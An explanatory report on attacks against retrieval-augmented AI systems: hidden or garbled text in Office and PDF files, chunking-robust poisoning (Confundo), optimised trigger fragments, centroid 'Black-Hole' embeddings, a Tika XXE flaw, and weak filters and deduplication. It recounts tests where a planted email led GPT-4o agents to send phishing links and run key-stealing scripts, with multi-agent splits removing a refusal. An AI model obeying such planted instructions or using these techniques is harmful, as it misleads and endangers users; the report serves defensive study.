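Li describes a manual with a footer that limits the pressure to 80 psi. A parser that reads only the body drops the footer, and the model summarises the manual without the safety limit. This can happen with no attacker involved. If an editor at the example company puts the new 30-day period in a text box above the old 90-day policy, some parsers will skip the box and store only the old policy.

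An attacker can also garble text at the level of single characters. Zero-width characters take up no space on the page, so inserting one in the middle of "refund" changes nothing for a reader but stops a keyword search from matching the word. Homoglyphs are letters from different alphabets that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Using either can also change the embedding. An attacker can garble the company's true policy only by editing it or supplying the template it was written in, but can put hidden text in any document they send.

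An attacker can change the order of words without hiding or garbling any text. One of Li's slides reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning the contractor covers the client's losses. Each word is in its own text box, and the boxes' vertical positions differ by much less than a pixel. A parser that sorts boxes strictly by vertical position returns "Client indemnifies Contractor". Li also stored the boxes in reverse order to mislead parsers that follow the order in the file. On a similar test slide, four of five PowerPoint parsers returned the boxes in the wrong order.

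### How much parsers differ

To find out what each parser reads, Li put unique marker strings in many parts of Office files and searched the output of ten widely used parsers for them. In 31 kinds of location, at least one parser's output differed from what a person would see. Nineteen were hidden from people but read by a parser, and 12 were visible but dropped. The results for Word files were:

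| Parser | Hidden but read | Visible but dropped |
|---|---|---|
| python-docx | 1 | 6 |
| Unstructured | 1 | 6 |
| Docling | 1 | 4 |
| docx2python | 2 | 4 |
| markitdown | 2 | 3 |
| Apache Tika | 3 | 1 |

Tika dropped the least visible text but returned the most hidden text, so switching parsers can reduce one problem while worsening the other. Tika was also the only one of seven spreadsheet parsers to return $1,000 instead of 1,000,000.

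Liu and Ming built 25 test PDFs, each with a different mismatch between the displayed page and the stored text. Among six tools that prepare text for AI systems, PyPDF returned the wrong text for 20 files, Docling for 18, PDFMiner and Unstructured for 17 each, OpenDataLoader for 11 and LlamaParse for 10. The last two counts are lower partly because those tools returned no usable text for some files, which also leaves gaps in a knowledge base.

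These differences can mislead AI products already in use. In March 2026 Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services with 25 mismatches, trying each one ten times. Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of them misled it at least once. When they removed the mismatches from the files, none of 1,260 runs produced the false answer. In October 2026 Li tested four chat assistants and four coding agents with five crafted Office files. The files misled them in 64 per cent of trials, and the spreadsheet with the thousands format did so in 88 per cent. Gemini failed every trial, while three of the five files never misled ChatGPT. Both studies gave the systems individual files to read, so they are evidence of how real products parse files but don't show what happens after a file enters a large store.

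A company can't simply ban the features involved, because many files use them. In Li's sample of 2,229 files from public collections, 71 per cent of presentations had speaker notes, 56 per cent of Word documents had footers, and 7 per cent of spreadsheets displayed a value materially different from the stored one.

### The data loader tests

Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, tested this weakness in RAG systems. They described nine classes of poisoning attack and wrote a toolkit with 19 techniques for DOCX, HTML and PDF files. Some techniques inject invisible text, and others obfuscate visible text. The team tested them against five popular data loaders, the components that open a file and return its text, and the attacks succeeded in 74.4 per cent of 357 scenarios.

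That rate measures how often a manipulation survived parsing by the loaders, not how often a model gave a wrong answer. It also averages techniques with very different results. According to *Enterprise AI Security Analysis*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, altered fonts and homoglyphs succeeded every time, while text hidden in a file's metadata mostly failed. A different mix of techniques would have given a different average, so 74.4 per cent is not the chance that a manipulation in a given document will succeed against a given pipeline. The summary also singles out DOCX as a format with significant risk.

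Castagnaro and colleagues then tried the attacks on six complete RAG systems. Some were pipelines they could inspect, and others were closed services, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants. They report high success rates and attacks that got past filters. This is the most direct evidence that manipulated files can affect answers drawn from a document store, and the closed-service results come from real products. The public version of the code, Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, supports only part of the study, because three of its five families of injection technique are still placeholders.

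### Where a document is cut

Chunking can also change what a text means. Suppose the policy contains these 24 words:

> Customers on any plan can ask for a refund within 30 days of purchase. Shipping costs are not refunded.

With chunks of nine words and no overlap, the first ends at "Customers have 30" and the second begins "days from the date of purchase". Neither contains the complete rule. With an overlap of three words, each chunk starts six words after the previous one:

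1. Refunds are available on all plans. Customers have 30
2. Customers have 30 days from the date of purchase
3. date of purchase to ask for one. Shipping costs
4. one. Shipping costs are not refunded.

The second chunk now contains the rule, because the overlap copied "Customers have 30" into it. The store also contains 33 words instead of 24, because text in an overlap appears in two records. If an attacker's short phrase falls in an overlap, removing only one of the two records leaves the phrase in the store.

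Real chunks are much longer, but the same thing can happen to whole sentences. If an archived page begins "This policy ended in March" and states the 90-day rule three paragraphs later, the rule may end up in a chunk without the warning. No check for hidden text would flag that chunk, because every word in it is genuine.

### Why chunking weakens poisoning, and how Confundo adapts

Splitting documents into chunks can also split planted text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that earlier studies overestimated how well poisoning attacks work because they often used documents too short to need splitting. An attacker usually doesn't know the chunk size or where the boundaries will fall. A boundary in the middle of the planted text may leave the words that match the question in one chunk and the false answer in another.

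Confundo is a small language model that Hu and colleagues trained to write planted text that survives this. For each target question and false answer, it writes a text *p* and receives a reward with four parts:

*R*(*p*) = *R*(retrieval) + *R*(answer) + *R*(rewording) + *R*(fluency)

The first two parts reward text that resembles the question and makes a stand-in model give the false answer. The third rewards text that still works when a user rephrases the question, and the fourth rewards natural wording. To prepare for chunking, the training software cuts each text at a random point and scores both pieces. The reward is the higher score:

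max(*R*(beginning), *R*(end))

The model therefore learns to write text in which at least one piece still works no matter where the text is split. In the published example, the false answer appears three times in short sentences.

The test systems used chunks of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and gave the answering model the three best matches. On questions about Harry Potter, Confundo produced the attacker's chosen false answer 88 per cent of the time when Llama3-8b wrote the answers, compared with 54 per cent for AuthChain, the best earlier attack. Confundo's texts averaged 31 words and AuthChain's 115. Confundo's success rate fell to 59 per cent without the training for real pipelines. Larger chunks slightly weakened Confundo because they surrounded its short text with more genuine material. They made some older attacks more effective by cutting their texts less often, so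 no chunk size is safest against every attack.

Common defences helped only a little in laboratory tests. The success rate was still 78 per cent when a second model re-ranked the search results, and 73 per cent when the system paraphrased both the question and the retrieved chunks. Hu and colleagues also hid Confundo's text in the HTML of an invented academic's homepage, as a way for site owners to deter unauthorised copying. The page looked the same to visitors, but a RAG system built from it could then answer only 2 of 40 questions it had previously answered correctly.

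*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that surrounding planted text with genuine material reduces its effect on AI systems that search the web and write reports. About 130 planted words at the end of a long Reddit thread made up at most 3.9 per cent of the retrieved material. The conditional mention rate, which measures how often the planted content appeared in the reports, was still 52.5 per cent for Co-STORM and 29.7 per cent for OmniThink, which selects chunks by their embeddings.

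### When a document attacks the parser

A faulty parser can give an attacker access to the machine it runs on. A flaw in Apache Tika, the parser with the fewest omissions in Li's tests, was published on 4 December 2025 as CVE-2025-66516. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail* describes it as XML external entity injection through a crafted XFA file inside a PDF. XFA is an XML format for fillable forms.

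In XML, an entity is a name that software replaces with other content while reading the file. An external entity's content comes from outside the file, such as from another file on the same machine or from a network address. An attacker could place an external entity in the form and send the PDF to the company as an attachment. The connector automatically passes the PDF to Tika, without anyone having to open it, and Tika tries to fetch the content with its own access rights.

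ThaiCERT's *Critical XML External Entity (XXE) Vulnerability Found in Apache Tika* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0, while OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) lists 9.8. ThaiCERT warns that attackers might reach sensitive internal data and notes that many search indexing systems use Tika. One inference is that a knowledge base's pipeline might store content fetched through the flaw as part of the document, so that the assistant could quote a private file.

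An earlier entry, CVE-2025-54988, had placed the same flaw in Tika's PDF module, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66516* explains that the flaw and its fix were in the core module. A company that updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable until it installed version 3.2.2 or later of the core module.

### Checking the text before storing it

The most direct check for hidden text compares the parser's output with the page as a person sees it. Murray's tool PhantomLint looks for passages that resemble known hostile instructions. For each match, it makes an image of that part of the page, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and reports any suspicious words that are in the file but not in the image. It found the hidden instructions in all 113 of Murray's real documents and raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at the machine learning conference ICML.

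The perfect detection rate calls for some caution because Murray found many of the documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the tool's list. PhantomLint would probably miss a hidden sentence about a 180-day refund period, since it doesn't resemble a hostile instruction. Catching that sentence would require comparing every passage. Even the selective version averaged 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, so 100,000 such papers would take that laptop about 79 days.

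A company could instead discard the parser's text and store only what OCR reads from the page. This would keep out invisible text, but OCR would introduce its own errors, and the system would have to run it on every file. Liu and Ming found signs that one commercial chat service used page images for short PDFs but switched to text extraction for longer ones, which let the hidden text through.

For Office files, Li proposes a faster method called Prism, which uses the file's display rules to work out what a person would see and sends only unclear cases to a slower check that renders the document. The fast step takes about half a millisecond per document. Li reports that Prism also works on previously unseen attack texts. Unlike PhantomLint, it doesn't depend on a list of hostile phrases, so it could also catch an ordinary false statement in hidden text.

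Filters that read only the extracted text are much worse at finding hidden instructions than detectors that also use the file's structure. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested detectors on 2,919 PDFs, 973 of which contained hidden instructions. PromptGuard, which reads only text, found about a quarter of them. A detector that also used the PDF's structure found 971, but wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files (4 per cent). The test files were all computer-generated, and this detector did worse than chance at ranking files whose instructions were spelled out by the first letters of words or lines, a method missing from its training. Even so, the comparison is a good reason to inspect a file before parsing discards its layout.

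Removing invisible characters is much simpler. tianpan.co (2026) recommends deleting zero-width characters, stripping metadata and applying Unicode normalisation, which converts variant forms of a character into a standard one. Deleting zero-width characters restores the words they split, but tianpan.co gives no measured results for these steps. Normalisation doesn't convert a Cyrillic "a" into a Latin one, so homoglyphs need a separate check for mixed alphabets. Some zero-width characters are part of normal spelling in languages such as Persian, so deleting them everywhere would damage genuine text.

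These checks do not protect the machine if the parser is vulnerable. The usual precaution is to run the parser in isolation, with no network connection and no access to files other than the one it is reading. An external entity in a PDF would then have nothing useful to fetch, though this is an inference from how the Tika flaw works and not a measured result. Isolation does not change the text that the parser returns, so white text containing a false refund period would still reach the store.

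## How a poisoned record gets retrieved

A false text in the store must still meet two conditions to change an answer, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. For a target question *Q*, a false answer *R* and a planted text *P*, they are:

retrieval: *P* ∈ top-k(*Q*)  generation: LLM(*Q*, *P*) = *R*

For the attack to work, the planted text must be among the k records nearest to the question, and it must lead the model to give the false answer. These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a persuasive false statement may be worded too differently from the question to be retrieved.

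### PoisonedRAG and later tests

Zou and colleagues wrote each planted text in two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to produce the false answer. GPT-4 wrote the second part, a statement of about 30 words giving the false answer, for example that Tim Cook had become head of OpenAI. If a model that read only this statement didn't give the false answer, GPT-4 tried again, needing about two attempts on average. The team then put the target question in front of the statement, because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model can instead adjust the opening words to bring the text's embedding closer to the question's.

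The team planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2 model answered from the top five results:

| Planted text | Share of top five that was planted | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False statement only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false statement | 96% | 97% |

The 97 per cent result made the attack well known, but the test favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so the model usually saw no genuine passages. The models tested also date from 2023 or earlier. When Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) allowed only one planted text per question in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, the same method misled Llama 2 on 58 per cent of questions. As the Confundo study argued, many early tests also used texts too short for chunking to split.

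A poisoned record doesn't always need the copied question. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several passages, records containing only the false statement filled 99 per cent of the top five results and produced the false answer every time.

### The score a new record must beat

Suppose a customer asks the example company's assistant how long they have to request a refund, and the assistant reads the top five records. The honest records nearest to the question have these invented scores:

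| Honest record | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Refund policy, 30 days | 0.84 |
| Refund FAQ | 0.81 |
| Where to send returns | 0.77 |
| Cancelling an order | 0.74 |
| Shipping costs | 0.71 |

A new record has to score above 0.71 to enter the top five. A long ticket about a broken lamp that mentions a 180-day refund period once might score 0.62, so it would not be retrieved. If the customer uses the question as the ticket's subject line and states the 180-day period straight after it, the score might rise to 0.79, which would put the ticket in third place and push out the shipping record. The model would then receive both "30 days" and "180 days" and could answer with either. The attacker would need five records scoring above 0.84 to push out the real policy as well, which is one reason to plant copies.

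The threshold can also fall without any change to the ticket. Suppose the next two legitimate records score 0.65 and 0.60. If a failed update removes the policy and the FAQ from the store, the fifth-best legitimate score drops to 0.60, and the rambling ticket, which scores 0.62, is now retrieved.

Chang and colleagues call the score of the kth honest record the corpus competition level, and it predicted quite well where their attack succeeded. In NFCorpus, a medical collection, the level averaged 0.64 and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The number of documents made no visible difference. A company is therefore most exposed on subjects it has written little about, even if its store is large.

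*The RAG Paradox* (2025) describes a live test that fits this pattern, in which researchers planted false documents for two commercial products, ChatGPT and Perplexity, to find. For questions about fictional people, the products retrieved the planted documents almost every time, and accuracy fell by 95 per cent in ChatGPT and 65 per cent in Perplexity. For rare species, ChatGPT retrieved them in 20 per cent of cases and Perplexity in 40 per cent, and accuracy fell by 15 per cent. Fictional people have few accurate pages to compete with the false ones, and the models know nothing about them from training. However, both products were searching the web rather than a company's knowledge base.

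### One email and an ordinary question

Many earlier studies of hostile instructions bypassed the search step, either by placing the text directly in the prompt or by having the user ask about the "latest email" when the attacker's email was the latest. Chang and colleagues instead ran ordinary questions against 11 public collections. A hostile instruction with no special preparation never reached the top five results in any of them.

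They then put a short trigger fragment in front of the instruction, solely to raise the similarity score. Their software tries thousands of random token sequences and gets the embedding of each resulting text from the provider. It keeps the sequences that score best against the target question and draws the next batch mostly from their tokens. After 30 rounds, it has a fragment of about ten tokens. With OpenAI's small embedding model, this cost about $0.21 per question. A single planted text then reached the top five results almost every time in most collections. In MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, the fragment had to be about 15 tokens long for the text to reach the top five more than 80 per cent of the time.

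The attacker doesn't need to see the store but has to guess both the question and the embedding model. Fragments built for a small Qwen model worked only 10 per cent of the time against OpenAI's model, while fragments built for OpenAI's model worked an average of 74 per cent of the time across the eight models tested. Chang and colleagues didn't test systems that re-rank results or combine embeddings with keyword search, though many company systems do.

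For a complete attack, they used the Enron emails, a public archive of one company's real correspondence. They generated ten questions about subjects that came up often in one employee's mail and planted a single hostile email for each. The AI system searched the mailbox and could also send email and run code. The most effective emails contained the trigger fragment, the user's question and the instruction:

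| What the email told the system to do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run a script that steals login keys, one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run the same kind of script, several agents | 80% | 36% |

The search returned the hostile email in at least 98 per cent of cases for every task, so the differences in results come almost entirely from what the models did after reading it. GPT-4o nearly always refused to run the script when it worked alone. In the multi-agent system, one agent read the email and another ran code. Chang and colleagues suggest that the second agent trusted the script because it came from another agent, and the second agent never received the email or the user's question.

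The abstract gives the success rate with several agents as "over 80%", but the detailed results show an average of 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7 points over five repetitions. The questions were ordinary, but the attacker knew each one in advance and copied it into the email. GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current systems. The test still shows that one email can get through a realistic search, and that dividing work among agents can remove a safeguard that a single agent has.

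The fixed-answer task is closest to the refund example. It rarely worked, but the 180-day ticket differs in that it contains no command for the model to refuse. Whether the model relies on the ticket depends on what else is in the top five results, how the prompt labels each source, and what the model learned in training. It may have learned who runs OpenAI, but it will not have learned a small company's refund policy.

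### When the attacker doesn't know the question

*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* (ICLR 2026) criticises attacks that depend on a known question. It argues that the attacker would have to watch conversations and insert texts in real time, so temporarily freezing new data would stop them. The DirtyRAG attack needs neither the question nor inside access to the target system. It uses a language model to write the planted passages, and the attacker can tell the model what message to include. The attack in *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) also works without the question or inside access.

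The objection about surveillance is weaker for a company's knowledge base, because anyone can guess that customers will ask about refund periods, and that guess will still hold next month. Attacks that don't require knowing the question matter more when the attacker wants to reach many users, whatever they ask. The long email in EchoLeak, with sections on many office subjects, was a simple version of such an attack on a real product.

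### The Black-Hole attack

A far more general attack relies only on the positions of the embeddings, not their meaning. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, found that a record placed near the centroid, the average position of the stored embeddings, becomes a close neighbour of a great many questions. They call this the Black-Hole attack. Hardly any legitimate records lie near the centroid, so planted ones have little competition for retrieval.

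This happens because embeddings have many dimensions. Suppose the embeddings are independent random points scattered around a centre, and their average squared distance from it is 1. The squared deviations of two points add up on average, so the average squared distance between them is 2. A typical point is therefore about 1 away from the centre but about √2, or 1.41, away from another typical point.

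With few dimensions, some points still happen to lie close together. If the points spread equally in all *d* directions, the squared distance between two of them typically varies by a fraction √(2/*d*) of its average, which is 45 per cent for 10 dimensions but only 4.5 per cent for 1,000. For another point to be as close as the centre, its squared distance would have to be 50 per cent below the average, which happens often with 10 dimensions and practically never with 1,000. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour with 10 dimensions but could be the nearest for every point with 1,000.

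Adding more records makes a close honest neighbour more likely, but only slowly. Li and colleagues prove that, for data with a bell-shaped distribution, the centre stays nearest to a given point with probability at least 1 − δ if roughly

*d*(effective) ≳ log(*n*/δ)

where *n* is the number of records and *d*(effective) is the number of dimensions in which the embeddings vary substantially. The proof also requires that no single direction accounts for too much of the variation. Similar reasoning applies to cosine similarity, with the average direction in place of the average position.

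Real documents cluster by topic, so many of them are far from the store's overall centre. When Li and colleagues planted records only at that centre, the planted records filled about 30 per cent of the top ten results. They then divided the store into more than 3,000 clusters and planted records at the centre of each. These records made up 1 per cent of the store. With exact search, they filled 68 to 77 per cent of the top ten on HotpotQA, 47 to 58 per cent on Natural Questions and 30 to 55 per cent on MS MARCO, depending on the embedding model. Approximate indexes such as HNSW gave similar results.

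The attacker would need to add about 52,000 records to HotpotQA, or one per cent of its 5.2 million passages, compared with five per question for PoisonedRAG. A company that monitors how many records each job adds would have a good chance of noticing an addition that large.

#### What access the attack needs

The Black-Hole attack requires the attacker to choose a record's embedding first and then attach any text to it. To do this, the attacker needs to write directly to the database or supply a file that already contains embeddings. A customer who submits a ticket can't choose its embedding, because the company's embedding model calculates it from the words.

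Li and colleagues tested four levels of knowledge and access:

- **Full export.** The attacker copies all the stored embeddings and calculates the cluster centres from them.
- **Partial export.** A copy of only 10 per cent of the embeddings was enough to fill 62 per cent of the top ten on HotpotQA.
- **Public questions.** The attacker sees none of the stored embeddings, but runs questions from public datasets through the same embedding model and uses the centres of those. Planted records filled more than 30 per cent of the top ten in 10 of 14 collections, and 98 per cent in one about climate claims.
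- **Poisoned download.** The attacker publishes a dataset with ready-made embeddings, and the victim loads it. In tests with three public datasets, planted records filled more than 71 per cent of the top ten.

The first three levels also require a way to insert raw embeddings into the target database. A poisoned download requires no access to the victim's systems, so it is the most realistic route for an outsider. A company could avoid this attack by discarding the supplied embeddings and computing its own from the text, because the new embeddings would reflect what the planted texts actually say. Li and colleagues note that recomputing a whole store with a new model removes the planted embeddings, but they consider this too expensive to do often.

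#### Effect on answers and filters

Li and colleagues measured the damage by poisoning the store of LongRAG, a question-answering system. They scored its answers by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA, from 44.5 to 33.3 on 2WikiMQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue. These drops show that the answers got worse, but they don't show that the system gave answers the attacker had chosen. A planted record that is retrieved for thousands of unrelated questions can't contain an answer to each of them, so the attack is better suited to sabotage, spam or phishing links than to planting a specific falsehood, such as a wrong refund period.

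Two published filters gave only partial protection on HotpotQA. One of them, SeCon-RAG, divides the store into clusters and flags records too close to a cluster's centre, where an attacker with a full export puts them. It caught 98.3 per cent of those records but only 13.5 per cent of records based on public questions, because questions occupy somewhat different positions from documents and so have different cluster centres.

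TrustRAG splits the top ten results for each question into two groups and flags the more tightly packed one. It flagged 73.7 per cent of planted records from the full-export attack and 58.3 per cent of those based on public questions. But if eight of the top ten are planted, removing three-quarters of them still leaves two planted records and at most two genuine ones. TrustRAG also leaves the planted records in the database, so they can be retrieved again in the next search.

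Li and colleagues also tried subtracting the average from every embedding and rescaling the result. This cut the planted share on HotpotQA to 1.7 per cent, but the search then found only 59 per cent of the results it should have returned. Another method, which removes records that appear unusually often in trial searches, reduced the planted share from 77 to 7 per cent for the full-export attack, but only from 93 to 92 per cent for the attack using public questions.

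### Filters between the search and the model

Search-time filters check the retrieved texts before they reach the model. One common signal is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Other signals are close similarity among the results, contradictions between them, and wording that resembles a command.

Published tests often make such filters look better than they are. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, point out that PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question in front of every planted text, so a filter can do well just by spotting the copied question. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, at least 8 used planted texts of this kind, and 12 didn't report how many honest texts the filter blocked at the setting it would use in practice.

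Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's own texts and changed nothing else. In their store, 93 per cent of the texts still reached the search results for their target question, but several filters became much worse at catching them:

| Filter | Missed, question copied | Missed, question deleted | Honest texts blocked, question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only for the copied question | 0% | 88% | 2% |
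| RAGuard | 19% | 76% | 6% |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Contradiction check | 94% | 87% | 39% |

Kumar and Sahaym included the filter that looks only for the copied question as a baseline, not as a serious defence. With the question copied, it beat RAGuard, which combines perplexity with similarity to the question. TrustRAG performed well in that test, but on financial documents it blocked two-thirds of the legitimate texts. On medical documents it missed none of the planted texts at first, but missed 83 per cent when the attacker padded them with meaningless shuffled words.

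Kumar and Sahaym's 93 per cent retrieval rate seems to conflict with PoisonedRAG's test, in which false statements without the question filled only 48 per cent of the top five results. The rates probably differ because Kumar and Sahaym's poisoned records had a lower score to beat. Their store held about 24,000 documents instead of 2.7 million, and they counted the top ten results. They also used a different embedding model.

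Reports on perplexity filters disagree as well. DirtyRAG states that a trivial perplexity filter reaches an AUC of 0.9 or more against earlier attacks. AUC is the chance that a filter rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kumar and Sahaym measured 0.77 on PoisonedRAG's texts and 0.99 on medical texts they generated from the same template. A filter's accuracy seems to depend heavily on who or what wrote the planted text. Perplexity filters detect strings of random tokens well but often miss fluent lies. Chang and colleagues evaded them by repeating their hostile text, which lowered its perplexity below that of honest documents.

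A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a filter blocks anything, because in use it has to apply a fixed threshold. Kumar and Sahaym's trained filter kept an AUC of 0.95 on the padded medical texts but missed 98.6 per cent of them at its normal threshold. Lowering the threshold until it blocked 5 per cent of legitimate texts reduced the misses to 32 per cent. An attacker who could query the filter got 97.7 per cent of planted texts past it, and Kumar and Sahaym don't recommend the filter as a defence.

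*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. Kumar and Sahaym quote its finding that content-based filters had "negligible impact" on optimised attacks.

Detectors trained to find hostile instructions do much better at that narrower task. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read the question and the retrieved text together. This helps with a sentence such as "Delete all previous output", which is normal in a software manual but suspicious in a news article. On 659 test cases, the detector caught 99.4 per cent of hostile instructions and wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of harmless texts. A public classifier from Protect AI, which read only the retrieved text, caught 88.8 per cent and wrongly flagged 7 per cent. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M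 caught 90 per cent but wrongly flagged 69 per cent, which would make it unusable for a store full of manuals.

Rai's test cases came from the same generator as the training data, so the detector would probably do worse on attacks written by someone else. Rai also gave it 300 of PoisonedRAG's false passages, and it caught only two. The detector was trained to find instructions, and these passages contain only false facts. A company that installs such a detector will block many emails like the ones in Chang's test but should expect it to miss a false refund period.

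Some attackers make false facts even harder to filter by presenting them as corrections. Kumar and Sahaym describe CorruptRAG, an attack that introduces the false answer with the phrase "the latest data confirms". An attacker could write a ticket in the same form, claiming that the refund period has changed from 30 days to 180. The wiki editor's genuine change from 90 days to 30 might be worded the same way, and a filter that checks only the text could not then tell the two apart.

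## Duplicate records and failed deduplication

A pipeline compares texts when it loads them, and it has the same trouble telling a correction from a forgery. In the refund example, three new texts might closely resemble the old wiki page: the editor's correction, a ticket in which a customer has pasted the policy with a false figure, and an exact copy that someone forwarded by email. Ideally, the pipeline would replace the old page with the correction, keep the ticket separate, and discard the forwarded copy. The outcome depends on how the pipeline decides that two records are the same.

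### Four tests for the same record

The first test compares identifiers, which are keys for individual records, such as a page's address plus the chunk's position on the page. A store that holds one record per identifier overwrites the old record when a new one arrives with the same key. Overwriting is right when the new record corrects the old one, but it destroys text if two unrelated records share a key.

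The second test compares hashes. A hash function, such as MD5, SHA-1 or SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Identical texts always have the same fingerprint, so the test finds exact copies. It misses a copy with even one extra space, because changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint.

The third test measures how much of their wording two texts share. The pipeline lists every overlapping sequence of, say, five characters in each text and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets *A* and *B*:

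J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The numerator counts the sequences in both texts, and the denominator counts those in either. "90 days" and "30 days" each contain three sequences. They share two and have four distinct sequences between them, so their similarity is 0.5.

The fourth test treats records as the same if their embeddings are close enough. The memory system for AI agents in *Entity-Collision* (2026) checks new entries for duplicates using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.92. Later, it suppresses the less important entry in any pair above 0.95.

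Comparing full sets of sequences is slow, so pipelines often estimate the Jaccard similarity, J, with MinHash. A hash function assigns each sequence a number that looks random, and the pipeline keeps only the smallest number for each text. The two smallest numbers match only if the sequence with the smallest number overall is in both texts. Every sequence in the two texts is equally likely to be that one, so the probability of a match is J. With 128 hash functions, each text gets a signature of 128 numbers, and the share of positions that match estimates J.

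A store of 100,000 texts still has about 5 billion pairs to compare. Pipelines therefore divide each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compare only texts with at least one identical band. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) derives the probability of this. If two texts have similarity *s*, all the numbers in one band match with probability *s*^*r*, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − *s*^*r*. All *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*, and the pipeline compares the texts with probability

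P(*s*) = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

For *Zyda* (2024), a dataset for training language models, the developers used 32 bands of 4 to find pairs with a similarity of at least 0.4, and 9 bands of 13 for pairs of at least 0.8. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Similarity | 32 bands of 4 | 9 bands of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | over 99.9% | 40% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 93% |
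| 0.98 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The stricter setting misses most pairs that only just reach its threshold. Tests in *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) confirmed that using more bands missed fewer true pairs but produced more false ones, while using more numbers per band did the opposite. The worst case produced about 250 false positives in a set of 521 documents. Some systems then check each candidate pair more closely. *LSHBloom* (2024), a method designed to save memory, instead treats a document as a duplicate if even one band matches.

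### Copies that crowd out other evidence

A missed duplicate leaves several copies in the store, and each can take a place in the top-k. Suppose a customer's ticket about a 180-day refund period scores 0.86 for the usual refund question, just above the real policy at 0.84. The customer then submits the same ticket five times:

| Place | One ticket | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket, 180 days (0.86) | Ticket, 180 days (0.86) |
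| 2 | Refund policy, 30 days (0.84) | Ticket, 180 days (0.86) |
| 3 | Refund FAQ (0.81) | Ticket, 180 days (0.86) |
| 4 | Where to send returns (0.77) | Ticket, 180 days (0.86) |
| 5 | Cancelling an order (0.74) | Ticket, 180 days (0.86) |

The model receives both figures when there is one ticket, but five copies push the real policy out of the results, even though it is still in the store and its score hasn't changed. Copying doesn't raise a text's score, so it can only push out records that rank below that text. If the ticket scored 0.79, its five copies would take third, fourth and fifth place, below the policy and the FAQ.

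Accidental copies have the same effect. The 90-day page might also exist as a PDF on the shared drive, an email attachment and a quotation in three old tickets. Simultaneous jobs can load the same page twice, and resetting a watermark to an earlier date can reload months of old material.

Copies can also defeat checks that count sources, such as Patil's comparison of figures, because each copy of the 90-day page looks like a separate source that contradicts the correction. A pipeline can avoid this by counting all copies of a text as one source.

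### A correction mistaken for a duplicate

The opposite failure is a false match, in which the pipeline discards or overwrites a record that differs in an important way. Suppose the refund page has 600 characters, and therefore 596 overlapping five-character sequences. Changing "90" to "30" replaces one digit, which is part of five sequences. If all the sequences are distinct, the two versions share 591 and have 601 between them:

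J = 591 / 601 ≈ 0.98

According to Nguyen and colleagues, a typical MinHash filter has a threshold of 0.85, keeps the first copy and discards later ones. Such a filter would drop the correction, and the assistant would continue to answer "90 days", even with no attacker involved and the pipeline working as configured.

Shortening the text hardly helps, because a single changed digit in the middle brings the similarity below 0.85 only if the whole text is 65 characters or shorter. On the 600-character page, an editor would have to change about ten characters in widely separated places. Comparing longer sequences makes the similarity more sensitive to small changes. *Zyda* used sequences of 13 words, and if the page has about 100 words, one changed word affects 13 of its 88 sequences. The two versions then share 75 of 101 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.74, which is below the stricter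 threshold of 0.8.

Embeddings are no better at separating the two versions. Patil's altered tax passages had an average similarity above 0.99 to the originals, so a filter using either threshold in *Entity-Collision* would treat nearly all of them as duplicates.

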